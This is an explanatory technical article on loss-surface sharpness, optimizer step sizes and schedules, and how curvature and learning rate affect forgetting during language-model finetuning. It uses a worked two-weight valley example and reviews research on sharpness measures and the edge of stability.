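# Loss-landscape sharpness, step size and how far finetuning moves a model

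## Loss surfaces, step sizes and finetuning

Finetuning is further training of an already trained neural network, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset than the original. For example, developers turn a language model that can continue any kind of text into an assistant by finetuning it on instructions paired with good replies. Finetuning changes the network's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it turns an input into an output. An algorithm called an optimizer adjusts the weights in many small steps. The step size, better known as the learning rate and written η, is the number that multiplies the optimizer's update direction at each step.

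Step size affects where training ends up as well as how fast it gets there. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion found in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) that two finetuning runs can start from the same model, use the same data and reach the same training loss, yet the run with larger steps keeps less of what the model could do before. The difference must lie in where the weights ended up, and that depends on the shape of the loss around the starting point.

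### The loss as a surface

The loss measures how badly the network does on a dataset. For a language model, it is usually the negative log of the probability the model gave to the token (a word or word fragment) that came next, averaged over all positions in the text. For a fixed dataset, the loss is a function L(θ) of the weights θ alone. If there were only two weights, we could plot L as the height of a landscape over a flat map.

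Each dataset defines a different loss surface over the same model parameters, so finetuning involves at least two. The optimizer descends the finetuning loss and no longer uses the pretraining loss, which still measures how well the model predicts text in general.

A textbook chapter, Dive into Deep Learning's *Landscapes and Gradient Descent*, works with a valley simple enough to compute by hand:

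L(x₁, x₂) = 0.1x₁² + 2x₂²

The loss is lowest at the origin and rises gently along x₁ and steeply along x₂. The points (4.47, 0) and (0, 1) both have a loss of 2, although the first is more than four times as far from the origin. A loss value therefore identifies a contour rather than a single point on it. With a billion weights that contour is enormous, so two runs with equal training loss can produce quite different models.

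The gradient, g, is the vector of slopes, one for each weight. It points in the direction of steepest ascent. In the valley it equals (0.2x₁, 4x₂), so at (−5, −2) the downhill direction is (1, 8). This direction is nearly straight across the valley, even though most of the distance to the minimum is along the valley.

Slopes describe the surface only very close by. The second-order Taylor expansion adds the way the slopes themselves change. For a movement u away from θ,

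L(θ + u) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀu + ½uᵀHu

Here H is the Hessian, the square matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of the loss with respect to weights i and j. Grosse explains in *Taylor Approximations* that, as u gets shorter, the approximation's error shrinks faster than the squared length of u. This guarantee does not extend to large movements.

In the valley the expansion is exact, because the surface is quadratic, and H has 0.2 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Take one downhill step with η = 0.1 from (−5, −2), where the loss is 10.5. The movement is (0.1, 0.8). The slope term predicts a fall of 6.5, the curvature term gives back 1.28, and the loss lands at 5.28. In general, a step u = −ηg changes the loss by about

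−η‖g‖² + ½η²gᵀHg

In a gradient step of size η, the slope lowers the loss in proportion to η, and upward curvature along the gradient raises it in proportion to η². A large enough step therefore increases the loss. This is also why the curvature sets a stability limit on η.

Curvature depends on direction. The directional curvature along u is κ = uᵀHu / ‖u‖², which is 3.94 for the step just described, close to the valley's maximum curvature. Multiplying an eigenvector v of H by H only scales it, so Hv = λv. The scaling factor λ is called the eigenvalue, and it equals the curvature along v. Because H is symmetric, we can choose a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, as many as there are weights, and the curvature in any other direction is a weighted average of their eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue, λmax, is therefore the maximum curvature in any direction. It is called Hessian sharpness,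 or just sharpness.

In the valley, the eigenvectors of H happen to lie along the two axes. Rotating the valley by 45 degrees makes both diagonal entries of H 2.1 and the off-diagonal entries 1.9 in size. The eigenvalues are still 0.2 and 4, since the valley has not changed shape. Measuring curvature one weight at a time would give 2.1 for both weights and miss the difference between the flat and sharp directions.

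The surface curves upward along eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues and downward along those with negative ones. According to Grosse, real networks in training typically have a few large positive eigenvalues, some small ones of either sign, and a great many at zero, because many directions in weight space hardly affect the loss. The valley is therefore a fair simplification of a network's loss, as long as it has very few steep directions and a huge number of nearly flat ones.

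### How optimizers move the weights

Gradient descent is the plainest rule:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηgₜ

Computing g over a whole dataset for every step takes too much computation, so mini-batch stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the same rule with a gradient estimated from a small random batch. The estimate is right on average but noisy, and each step adds this noise to the weights, scaled by η.

Momentum replaces the latest gradient with a running combination of recent ones. Components that keep flipping sign, as happens when the weights bounce between the valley's steep walls, largely cancel, while components that persist along the floor add up. There are two conventions, which Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues set out in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022):

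mₜ₊₁ = β₁mₜ + gₜ₊₁  or  mₜ₊₁ = β₁mₜ + (1 − β₁)gₜ₊₁

In both versions, the step is −ηmₜ₊₁. With the common choice β₁ = 0.9 and a steady gradient, mₜ₊₁ approaches ten times the gradient in the first version and the gradient itself in the second. The same η can therefore move the parameters ten times as far in the first version, so step sizes quoted in different papers may not be directly comparable.

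A preconditioner changes the direction of the step as well as its length. It is a matrix P whose inverse multiplies the update:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηP⁻¹mₜ₊₁

When P is diagonal, P⁻¹ gives each weight its own step size. If P's diagonal entries are the valley's two curvatures, 0.2 and 4, the downhill direction at (−5, −2) changes from (1, 8) to (5, 2), which points exactly at the minimum. Dive into Deep Learning gives 7 steps to bring both coordinates within 1% of their starting distance with this preconditioner and η = 0.5, compared with 47 for plain gradient descent at its best constant step size. This improvement depends on the valley lying along the axes. If the valley is at 45 degrees to them, both diagonal entries are equal, and the preconditioner has the same effect as changing η.

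Adam, the usual starting point for language-model optimizers, never measures curvature. It builds its preconditioner from the size of recent gradients:

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ
vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

The square is taken weight by weight. Both averages start at zero, so Adam divides them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ to correct the early values, giving m̂ₜ and v̂ₜ. AdamW, the variant that most of the finetuning experiments use, then applies

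θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η[m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε) + γθₜ₋₁]

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The last term is weight decay, a steady pull of every weight towards zero with strength γ. For plain SGD such a pull is equivalent to adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights to the loss. For adaptive methods it is not, as Loshchilov and Hutter showed in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017), because the penalty's gradient would pass through the preconditioner along with everything else. AdamW keeps it outside.

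At the first step of AdamW, m̂ equals g and v̂ equals g², so, weight decay aside, nearly every weight moves by almost exactly η, whatever the size of its gradient. AdamW's η is therefore close to a distance per weight and isn't comparable with SGD's η. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards their pretrained values, so it doesn't stop them drifting away from those values. Rofin and colleagues finetune without weight decay.

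### Step-size schedules

Nearly all training runs change the step size η as they go. Most begin with a warmup, during which η rises linearly from near zero to its peak, η_max. Starting with small steps is safer because a randomly initialised network can be in a region where the loss is very sharply curved, and a full-sized step from there may make training diverge.

The simplest option after the warmup is a constant step size η, but most pretraining runs decay η because of gradient noise. In the standard convergence bound, which Princeton University's *advanced optimization* course notes use to compare schedules, progress grows with the sum of the step sizes and the noise penalty grows with the sum of their squares. Halving η therefore halves the progress per step but quarters the noise penalty. A decaying schedule takes large steps early in a run, when progress matters more, and smaller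 ones near the end, when noise causes most of the remaining error.

Cosine decay lowers η along half a cosine wave. If s is the fraction of the post-warmup training already done and α the final fraction of the peak,

η = η_max[α + ½(1 − α)(1 + cos πs)]

Warmup-stable-decay (WSD) holds η at its peak for most of the run and lowers it only in a final phase, the cooldown. With T the last step and T_stable the step at which a linear cooldown begins, during the cooldown

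η = η_max[α + (1 − α)(T − t)/(T − T_stable)]

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* that α lies between 0 and 0.1 in practice. Their pretraining runs last 80,000 steps, with 1,000 steps of warmup and a peak step size of 3 × 10⁻⁴. By step 70,000, a cosine schedule that decays to zero has fallen to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, while a WSD schedule whose cooldown starts at step 60,000 is still at 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, more than ten times as high. WSD is useful for researchers because it confines the decay to a known stretch of training. If some property of the model changes during the cooldown and not before, the step size is an obvious possible cause.

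### From pretraining to forgetting

In pretraining, the first and by far the most expensive stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge, general collection of text. Many developers now add mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data that may extend the model to new domains or longer documents, and commonly lower the step size further during this stage. Post-training then usually starts with supervised finetuning (SFT), which trains the model on example replies to instructions, and often continues with reinforcement learning, where the model generates replies and a reward signal scores them. The base checkpoint is the saved model from which finetuning starts.

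SFT also restarts the step-size schedule. In the pretraining runs of Yano and colleagues that use decay, η ends between zero and 3 × 10⁻⁵. They then finetune with peaks from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³. The largest peak is more than thirty times the highest final value in those decayed runs, though the comparison is rough because the two stages use different batch sizes.

What finetuning damages is harder to pin down than what it improves. Rofin and colleagues define it with two datasets, the finetuning data D_FT and a set D_out of tasks outside it. Finetuning has worked if it lowers the loss on D_FT:

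L(θ_FT, D_FT) < L(θ_base, D_FT)

The model has suffered catastrophic forgetting if its loss on the other tasks has become much larger:

L(θ_FT, D_out) ≫ L(θ_base, D_out)

"Much larger" has no agreed threshold, so it is more useful to treat forgetting as a quantity, namely how much pretrained capability finetuning removes. Some researchers measure it by the rise in pretraining loss, others by the fall in scores on benchmarks unrelated to the finetuning data. The two measures can give different results. For example, a model may grow less confident in every answer, which raises its loss, without changing which answer it ranks first.

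Forgetting also seems to depend on the base checkpoint. Jacob Springer and colleagues use the term "catastrophic overtraining" for cases in which longer pretraining yields a better base model but a worse finetuned one. This is a concern for developers, who now routinely train on hundreds or thousands of tokens per weight, far more than the compute-optimal figure of about 20.

Rofin and colleagues propose a causal chain that would explain both the matched-loss puzzle and overtraining. Training with large steps cannot settle where the loss surface curves too steeply, so lowering η late in pretraining lets the weights move into sharper regions, and the base checkpoint ends up in one. During finetuning, sharpness and step size together determine drift, which is how far the model's internal representations (the vectors that its layers compute from an input) move from those of the base model. Whether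 a given η is large or small depends on the curvature, so on this account a sharper starting point should have much the same effect as a bigger step. Drift then causes forgetting because the new representations overwrite ones that the old abilities relied on.

Each link could fail even if the others hold. Pretraining increases sharpness on the pretraining loss, but finetuning steps depend on the curvature of the finetuning loss, which may not be steep in the same directions. Drift might accompany forgetting without causing it. Some drift should also barely raise the loss. In the valley, moving 4.47 units along the floor raises it no more than moving one unit up the wall.

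That last point also shows that curvature could cause harm in two ways, by making the model move further during finetuning or by making the same amount of movement more harmful. Near a minimum of the pretraining loss the gradient is close to zero, so a displacement u from the base weights raises that loss by roughly ½κ‖u‖², where κ is the curvature of the pretraining loss along u. The first effect acts through ‖u‖ and the second through κ. Comparing a sharper and a flatter base model after displacements of equal length would separate the two effects. The models should forget about equally if the harm comes only from moving further, but the sharper one should still forget more if sharpness makes the same amount of movement more harmful.

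## What sharpness means and how it is measured

We need a measure of curvature to separate how far a model moves from how much that movement raises the loss. Papers on finetuning use at least six such measures. Each summarises a Hessian in a single number, but which of two models counts as sharper can depend on the measure.

### Four measures of the same valley

In the earlier valley, L = 0.1x₁² + 2x₂², the gradient at (−5, −2) is (−1, −8), and H has 0.2 and 4 on its diagonal.

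The largest eigenvalue, λmax, is 4. *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2022) describes it as a worst-case measure. An adversary who can move the weights a distance r in any direction from a minimum can raise the loss by about ½r²λmax. λmax also limits the step size η, since plain gradient descent becomes unstable when η exceeds 2/λmax.

The trace, tr(H), is the sum of the diagonal entries of H, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. In the valley it is 4.2. The trace determines roughly how much small random changes to the weights raise the loss on average. If we add independent, zero-mean Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every weight, the slope term averages to zero, and so do the products of noise on different weights, so the loss rises on average by about ½σ²tr(H). Dividing the trace by the number of weights gives the average curvature over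 all directions, which is 2.1 in the valley.

These two measures can rank models in opposite orders. A round bowl with a curvature of 3 in both directions has a smaller λmax than the valley but a larger trace, 6. In a large network, λmax can have very little effect on the trace. If one eigenvalue is 100 and a million others are 0.01, the trace is 10,100, and doubling λmax raises it by about 1%.

Preconditioned sharpness takes account of an adaptive optimizer's per-weight step sizes. It is the largest eigenvalue of

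P^(−1/2) H P^(−1/2)

where P is the preconditioner. This matrix is the Hessian we get after stretching each axis so that the optimizer's step becomes a plain gradient step. At Adam's first step, P has the absolute values of the gradient on its diagonal, which are 1 and 8 here. The rescaled curvatures are 0.2/1 and 4/8, so the preconditioned sharpness is 0.5. That doesn't make the valley eight times flatter for Adam, because the stretching has also changed the units. Preconditioned sharpness can also change while the weights stand still, since P depends on past gradients.

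Directional curvature, κ, depends on the direction in which the weights move. Along the gradient step it was 3.94. Adam's first step moves both weights by the same amount, so u points along (1, 1) and κ is 2.1. Along the valley floor, κ is only 0.2.

| Measure | What it summarises | Value at (−5, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian sharpness, λmax | the steepest-curving direction | 4 |
| Trace | all directions, added up | 4.2 |
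| Preconditioned sharpness | the steepest direction after Adam's rescaling | 0.5 |
| Directional curvature, gradient step | the direction of that step | 3.94 |
| Directional curvature, Adam's first step | the direction of that step | 2.1 |

Directional curvature is the most relevant of the four to forgetting, because finetuning moves the weights in a particular direction. It is also the only one that can't be computed before the finetuning data is chosen.

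### Finding the largest eigenvalue of a large network

The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store. Power iteration finds λmax without storing them. It starts from a random vector v, multiplies it by H, scales the result back to length one, and repeats. Each multiplication scales the part of v along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so v gradually turns toward the steepest direction. In the valley, starting from (1, 1), the curvature along v is 2.1. It rises to 3.99 after one multiplication and to 4, to four decimal places, after two. Convergence is this fast because one eigenvalue is twenty times the other. When the largest two are close together, power iteration takes many more multiplications.

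Each round needs only the product Hv. We compute it by taking the dot product gᵀv of the gradient g and v, then differentiating the result with respect to the weights while holding v fixed. This takes a few times as much compute as an ordinary gradient. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, a 2017 paper, used the method on an image classifier.

Sharpness is much harder to measure in language models. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* that solvers of this kind can need hundreds of rounds and may still fail to converge. Computing Hv also requires differentiating twice, which fast training routines such as FlashAttention typically do not support. As a result, most studies of Hessian sharpness have used networks of about 10 million weights.

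Estimating the full set of eigenvalues takes even more computation. In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) estimated them for a network of only 12,960 weights, using 500 runs of the Lanczos method, a more efficient relative of power iteration. Each run had 100 steps, so the estimate took about 50,000 Hessian-vector products.

### Critical sharpness

Kalra and colleagues avoid second derivatives by finding how large the next step could be before it raised the loss. If the optimizer's update is −ηΔθ, the critical step size η_c is the smallest η for which

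L(θ − ηΔθ) > L(θ)

Critical sharpness is 2/η_c. The search for η_c uses only forward passes, in which the model computes its loss on a batch without computing a gradient:

1. Start from a guess for η and compute the loss after a step of that size.
2. If the loss fell, keep doubling η until the loss exceeds its starting value. If it rose, keep halving η until the loss is below its starting value. Now η_c lies between two values, one twice the other.
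3. Test the midpoint of this interval and keep the half that contains η_c. Repeat until the lower end is within a sixteenth of the upper, which takes about four rounds.
4. Take the midpoint of what remains as η_c, and use it as the guess for the next measurement.

In the valley, the loss at (−5, −2) is 10.5. With plain gradient descent and a first guess of 0.1, steps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 all lower the loss, but a step of 0.8 raises it to 40.5. Four bisections narrow the interval to [0.5, 0.525]. The estimate of η_c is 0.5125, which gives a critical sharpness of 3.90.

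That search took eight evaluations because the guess was poor. In training, η_c usually changes little from one step to the next, so one or two tries are enough to bracket it. The whole measurement then takes five or six forward passes.

By the second-order expansion, the step changes the loss by about −ηΔθᵀg + ½η²ΔθᵀHΔθ. The two terms cancel, and the loss returns to its starting value, at η = 2Δθᵀg / ΔθᵀHΔθ. Critical sharpness is therefore about

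ΔθᵀHΔθ / Δθᵀg

For gradient descent Δθ equals g, and the expression becomes gᵀHg/‖g‖², the directional curvature along the gradient. Now write g as a sum of perpendicular unit eigenvectors, g = Σcᵢvᵢ, where cᵢ is the component of the gradient along vᵢ. Multiplying by H scales each term by its eigenvalue λᵢ, so

gᵀHg / ‖g‖² = Σcᵢ²λᵢ / Σcᵢ²

This is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it cannot exceed the largest, λmax. It equals λmax only if the gradient lies entirely along the direction of greatest curvature. In the valley, the weights are 1/65 on the eigenvalue 0.2 and 64/65 on the eigenvalue 4, which gives 3.94, and the line search was about 1% off.

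With an adaptive optimizer, Δθ is P⁻¹g, and the same argument in the stretched coordinates gives a weighted average of the preconditioned eigenvalues. For Adam's first step in the valley, this average is 4.2/9, or 0.47, just under the preconditioned sharpness of 0.5. It no longer equals the directional curvature, which was 2.1 for the same step. Momentum makes the result approximate because the update then also depends on past gradients.

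Critical sharpness can therefore rise because the surface has become steeper or because the gradient has turned towards directions that were already steep. In a small image classifier that Kalra and colleagues trained with full-batch gradient descent, λmax rose gradually, while critical sharpness stayed almost constant for some time and then jumped. They also cite earlier cases in which η_c reached 40/λmax, which puts critical sharpness at a twentieth of λmax. The two measures agreed better in a language model of about 100 million weights trained with AdamW, where critical sharpness rose and fell with preconditioned sharpness but was somewhat lower.

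Measuring critical sharpness on a finished checkpoint can require rebuilding the optimizer's state. For OLMo-2 7B, an openly released language model with 7 billion weights, Kalra and colleagues did not have the running averages that AdamW had built up in training. They held the weights fixed, let AdamW accumulate new averages for 100 steps, and then averaged η_c over the next 100. Their batches were about sixty times smaller than those of the original run. Critical sharpness depends on the update direction, which depends on the optimizer and the batch, so its values are best compared between checkpoints measured in the same way.

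### Estimating curvature with random noise

Rofin and colleagues use a different substitute for models of up to 8 billion weights. They add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 10⁻⁵ to all the weights and measure how much the model's next-token predictions change. They measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. They use about 4,000 items sampled from the Pile, a public pretraining corpus, and average over ten draws of noise per batch.

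Although they offer this as an estimate of sharpness, it doesn't estimate λmax. To see why, let p_θ(y) be the probability that the model with weights θ gives to the next token y, and let ε be the noise. The divergence between the original and the noisy predictions is the average of log p_θ(y) − log p_θ₊ε(y) over tokens drawn from the original model. Expanding the second logarithm to second order gives

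KL ≈ −εᵀE[∇log p_θ(y)] − ½εᵀE[∇²log p_θ(y)]ε

The first average is zero, because the probabilities must always add up to one. The matrix −E[∇²log p_θ(y)], averaged over the texts, is the Fisher matrix, F. That leaves ½εᵀFε. Rofin and colleagues put the two distributions in the opposite order, but this changes only the higher-order terms. Finally, average over the noise. The product εᵢεⱼ averages to σ² when i = j and to zero otherwise, so only the diagonal of F survives:

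E[KL] ≈ ½σ²ΣFᵢᵢ = ½σ²tr(F)

The Fisher matrix F and the Hessian H of the pretraining loss both average the second derivatives of −log p_θ(y), but H uses the tokens that come next in the data, while F uses tokens sampled from the model's predictions. They agree when the model's probabilities match those of the data, which should be roughly true of a well-trained model on pretraining text. The noise-based estimate is then about ½σ²tr(H), so it measures average curvature.

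This matters for the claim about finetuning because average curvature is a reasonable guide to the damage from random changes to the weights, but a less direct guide to stability, which depends on the steepest directions. In the earlier example with one eigenvalue of 100 and a million of 0.01, doubling λmax would halve the largest stable step size but barely change the noise-based estimate.

To check their estimate, Rofin and colleagues computed the true λmax for a series of pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-14m, a language model with 14 million weights. The estimate followed λmax closely, which shows that average and worst-case curvature can move together over a pretraining run. This is relevant because they use the estimate to compare checkpoints within a run. But the check covers one run of one model, hundreds of times smaller than the largest model they apply the estimate to, and the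 balance between a few steep directions and many flat ones could change with size. Two quantities that both have a trend over training will also correlate to some extent even if they are unrelated. The check makes the estimate a plausible stand-in for λmax, but testing a second model, preferably a larger one with a different step-size schedule, would strengthen the case considerably.

### The same weights on two loss surfaces

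The Hessian at a base checkpoint depends on the dataset used to compute the loss. Suppose the pretraining loss has a curvature of 0.2 along x₁ and 4 along x₂, while the finetuning loss has a curvature of 4 along x₁ and 0.2 along x₂. Both losses have a λmax of 4, but their sharpest directions differ. The finetuning step size is limited by the curvature along x₁, the direction in which movement raises the pretraining loss least.

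The noise-based estimate of Rofin and colleagues uses pretraining text, so it describes only the pretraining surface.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, take u from a finetuning run and H from the pretraining loss, so their κ measures the curvature of the pretraining loss along the movement that actually happened. As they note, u depends on the base model and its optimizer as well as on the data, so this κ describes the base model and the finetuning run together. Kalra and colleagues introduce relative critical sharpness, which also takes the update from one loss and measures the rise in another.

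The two surfaces also differ in slope at the base weights, which are usually close to a minimum of the pretraining loss but not of the finetuning loss. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that measures based on the worst rise in loss within a small radius reflect λmax near a minimum, but mostly reflect the size of the gradient elsewhere. A large worst-case rise in the finetuning loss at the start of finetuning may therefore only mean that the model has a lot left to learn.

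### Changing sharpness without changing the function

The best-known objection to all these measures comes from *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017). Many networks use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying its input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. We can therefore multiply one layer's weights by α and divide the next layer's by α without changing the function the network computes.

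Rescaling a network's weights can change its Hessian even when the network still computes the same function. For example, a network with one positive weight in each of two layers outputs w₁w₂ for the input 1. If the target is 1, the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². At any minimum, the Hessian has diagonal entries w₂² and w₁² and off-diagonal entries of 1, so its largest eigenvalue is w₁² + w₂². This eigenvalue is 2 at (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), although the network computes the same function at both points.

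Dinh and colleagues prove in general that any minimum of such a network with a nonzero Hessian has equivalent minima with arbitrarily large λmax and trace. In deeper networks, one rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, allow similar rescalings. For example, Andriushchenko and colleagues note that multiplying a transformer's query weights by α and dividing its key weights by α leaves its attention scores unchanged. If test accuracy depends only on the function a network computes, λmax alone can't determine that accuracy.

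Adaptive sharpness, which lets each weight move in proportion to its size, is one measure that this rescaling doesn't change. Near a minimum, its worst-case form amounts to multiplying each Hessian entry Hᵢⱼ by |wᵢ||wⱼ| before taking the largest eigenvalue. In the two-weight network, all four entries become 1 at both points, so adaptive sharpness is 2 at both. It can still depend on scale in other ways. With the usual classification loss, if a classifier already gets every training example right, enlarging its output layer lowers its adaptive sharpness.

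Another repair, from *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), is to multiply a Hessian-based measure by the squared length of the weights. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) uses only the relative sizes of the Hessian's eigenvalues, because a suitable change of coordinates can give the trace any value without changing those relative sizes. The theoretical bounds in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) combine sharpness with the size of the weights, because a rescaling that lowers one often raises the other.

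Kaur and colleagues respond, more practically, that ordinary training is unlikely to produce the lopsided networks in the proof.

For finetuning, however, a better reply is that a fixed optimizer treats equivalent networks differently. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) points out that rescaling changes the gradient as well as the Hessian, so the objection would count just as much against gradient-based training. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) likewise argues that the ordinary Hessian governs the dynamics of SGD, whether or not it predicts test accuracy.

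We can check this by finetuning the two-weight network towards a new target of 1.1, using gradient descent with η = 0.1. Both versions start with a loss of 0.005. From (1, 1), one step goes to (1.01, 1.01) and lowers the loss to 0.003. From (10, 0.1), it goes to (10.001, 0.2), where the output is 2.0 and the loss is 0.41. The same function, data and step size can therefore give either a small improvement or a large overshoot. Adam would not remove the difference, because its first step adds 0.1 to each weight, which takes the output to 1.21 from the first point and 2.02 from the second.

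Normalization layers, which rescale a network's internal signals to a standard size, create a related effect. Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* that the length of the weight vector feeding into such a layer changes the effective step size, even when it has no influence on the output. For plain SGD, doubling that length halves the gradient, so the same η turns the vector through only about a quarter of the angle.

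The ordinary, scale-dependent λmax is the right kind of measure for stability, as long as we keep the optimizer and parameterization fixed. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) uses it instead of the alternatives for this reason.

The objection also applies when we divide forgetting into distance and curvature. Raising the output of the two-weight network from 1 to 1.1 by changing only w₂ takes a movement of 0.1 from (1, 1), where the curvature in that direction is 1. From (10, 0.1), it takes a movement of 0.01, and the curvature is 100. The increase in old-task loss, ½κ‖u‖², is 0.005 in both cases. Rescaling changes the distance and the curvature but not the forgetting they produce together. When two base models differ in the scale of their weights, a comparison at equal distances partly reflects that scale, so it helps to report weight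 norms alongside distance and curvature.

### Sharpness as a predictor of generalization

Much of the interest in sharpness comes from the idea that flatter minima might give better results on new data. The intuition is that the loss surface for new data is a slightly shifted copy of the training surface, and a small shift raises the loss only slightly in a flat region. Some early experiments found that flatter minima did correlate with better results on new data, but later findings are mixed.

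Kaur and colleagues trained image classifiers to 99% accuracy on their training data, using a range of step sizes. With batches of 100 images, larger steps gave both a lower λmax and better test accuracy. With batches of 5,000, larger steps still lowered λmax, but beyond a certain point test accuracy stopped improving. They found the same pattern with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method designed to find flat regions.

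Sharpness measures that are unaffected by rescaling have not settled whether sharpness predicts error. Andriushchenko and colleagues computed one such measure, adaptive sharpness, for 50 copies of BERT, an older language model, each finetuned on the same data with a different random seed. Error rates on one test set ranged from about 45% to 95%, yet the rank correlation between sharpness and error did not exceed 0.04 on any test set.

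In some settings the relationship is reversed. When Tuci and colleagues trained a GPT-2 language model with 124 million weights from scratch using AdamW, sharper models tended to have a smaller gap between training and test loss. A measure they built from the full set of eigenvalues predicted the gap more consistently.

Andriushchenko and colleagues found another reversal in 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, nearly all finetuned to classify photographs. The flatter versions made more errors on unusual kinds of image, such as sketches. Larger finetuning steps were associated with both flatness and these errors, which the researchers attribute to smaller steps changing the pretrained features less. However, they measured sharpness at the end of finetuning. Large steps could still do more damage to a model that starts in a sharp region, even if it ends in a flat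 one.

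## The stability limit and the edge of stability

To see why plain gradient descent becomes unstable once η exceeds 2/λmax, take a single weight x with the loss ½λx², which has its minimum at zero and the same curvature λ everywhere. The gradient is λx, so one step gives

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηλxₜ = (1 − ηλ)xₜ

Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. Suppose λ is 50 and x starts at 1. With η = 0.03 the factor is −0.5, and x goes to −0.5, 0.25 and −0.125. It jumps over the minimum every time but lands closer. With η = 0.05 the factor is −1.5, and x goes to −1.5, 2.25 and −3.375. After ten steps it is nearly 58 away from the minimum. The boundary between converging and diverging is always at ηλ = 2, which here means η = 0.04. At that step size the factor is −1, and x bounces between 1 and −1 forever.

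The same calculation works for many weights. The gradient of a quadratic loss with Hessian H and minimum θ* is H(θ − θ*). The error θ − θ* can be written as a sum of eigenvectors of H, Σaᵢvᵢ. Since H multiplies each term by its eigenvalue λᵢ, a gradient step multiplies each aᵢ by 1 − ηλᵢ, independently of the others. The direction of highest curvature becomes unstable first, when its eigenvalue λmax exceeds the stability threshold, 2/η.

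In the valley with curvatures 0.2 and 4, the largest stable η is 0.5. At η = 0.6, the error along the steep direction grows by 40% a step, while the error along the floor shrinks by 12%.

Training can be unstable even when the next step lowers the loss. At η = 0.505, one step from (−5, −2) lowers the loss from 10.5 to 10.34, because the loss falls more along the valley floor than it rises across the valley. But the error across the valley grows by 2%, and if it keeps growing at that rate, it will eventually dominate the loss.

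For losses that are not quadratic, the descent lemma gives a similar guarantee. If the sharpness never exceeds S, each step lowers the loss by at least η(1 − ½ηS)‖g‖², which is positive whenever η is below 2/S. The traditional advice is therefore to keep η safely below that limit, but neural networks train successfully without following it.

### Sharpness climbs to the threshold

The first systematic account of training at the edge of stability was *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021). Its experiments used full-batch gradient descent, which computes each gradient over the whole training set and so has no sampling noise. Most of the networks classified images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

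They first trained a small network with η = 2/600, which set the threshold at 600. Apart from a brief dip at the start, the sharpness rose throughout training but never reached the threshold. They named this tendency progressive sharpening. In a larger network, trained with steps small enough to approximate a continuous path, sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. With any ordinary η, a network that sharpens this much will reach the threshold during training.

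They then trained the small network with η = 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200. Once the sharpness passed 200, the weights began to oscillate along the top eigenvector with growing amplitude, as the quadratic calculation predicts. For about 200 steps the oscillation was too small to affect the loss noticeably, and then the loss spiked. On a quadratic surface the oscillation would have kept growing, but here the sharpness stopped rising and hovered at or just above 200. In this regime, called the edge of stability, the loss went up and down from step to step but still fell over hundreds of steps.

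Cohen and colleagues also showed that the step size was limiting the sharpness. They trained at η = 2/200 until the network reached the edge of stability, then cut η to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to rise and continued until it reached the new threshold of 300. Pretraining schedules that decay η raise the limit on sharpness in the same way.

Smaller steps can keep a network away from the edge of stability, but training takes longer. In one comparison, a run with steps small enough to keep it stable needed 3,700 iterations, while a run with larger steps needed 1,000.

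Training at the edge also affects which examples the network learns first. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) split training runs into two branches when the sharpness reached 2/η. Both branches started from the same weights and used the same data, but one kept η while the other halved it, which raised the threshold to 4/η and took that branch off the edge for a while. The branch at the edge made faster progress on atypical and mislabelled images, and slower progress on typical images and those near the boundary between the two classes.

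Progressive sharpening has exceptions. Cohen and colleagues found that with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, sharpness typically drops at the end of training, as the network's predictions become more confident. They also saw less sharpening in wider or shallower networks and on easier tasks.

Short runs with small steps may not sharpen at all. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained image classifiers with ten optimizers and a very wide range of step sizes, using batches of 4,096 images. With the smallest steps, sharpness ended lower than it began. When they plotted sharpness against the number of steps times the effective step size, all the runs followed nearly the same curve, which fell and then rose. The runs with the smallest steps had not got far enough along it. The optimizer made little difference to this curve until a run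 approached the edge of stability.

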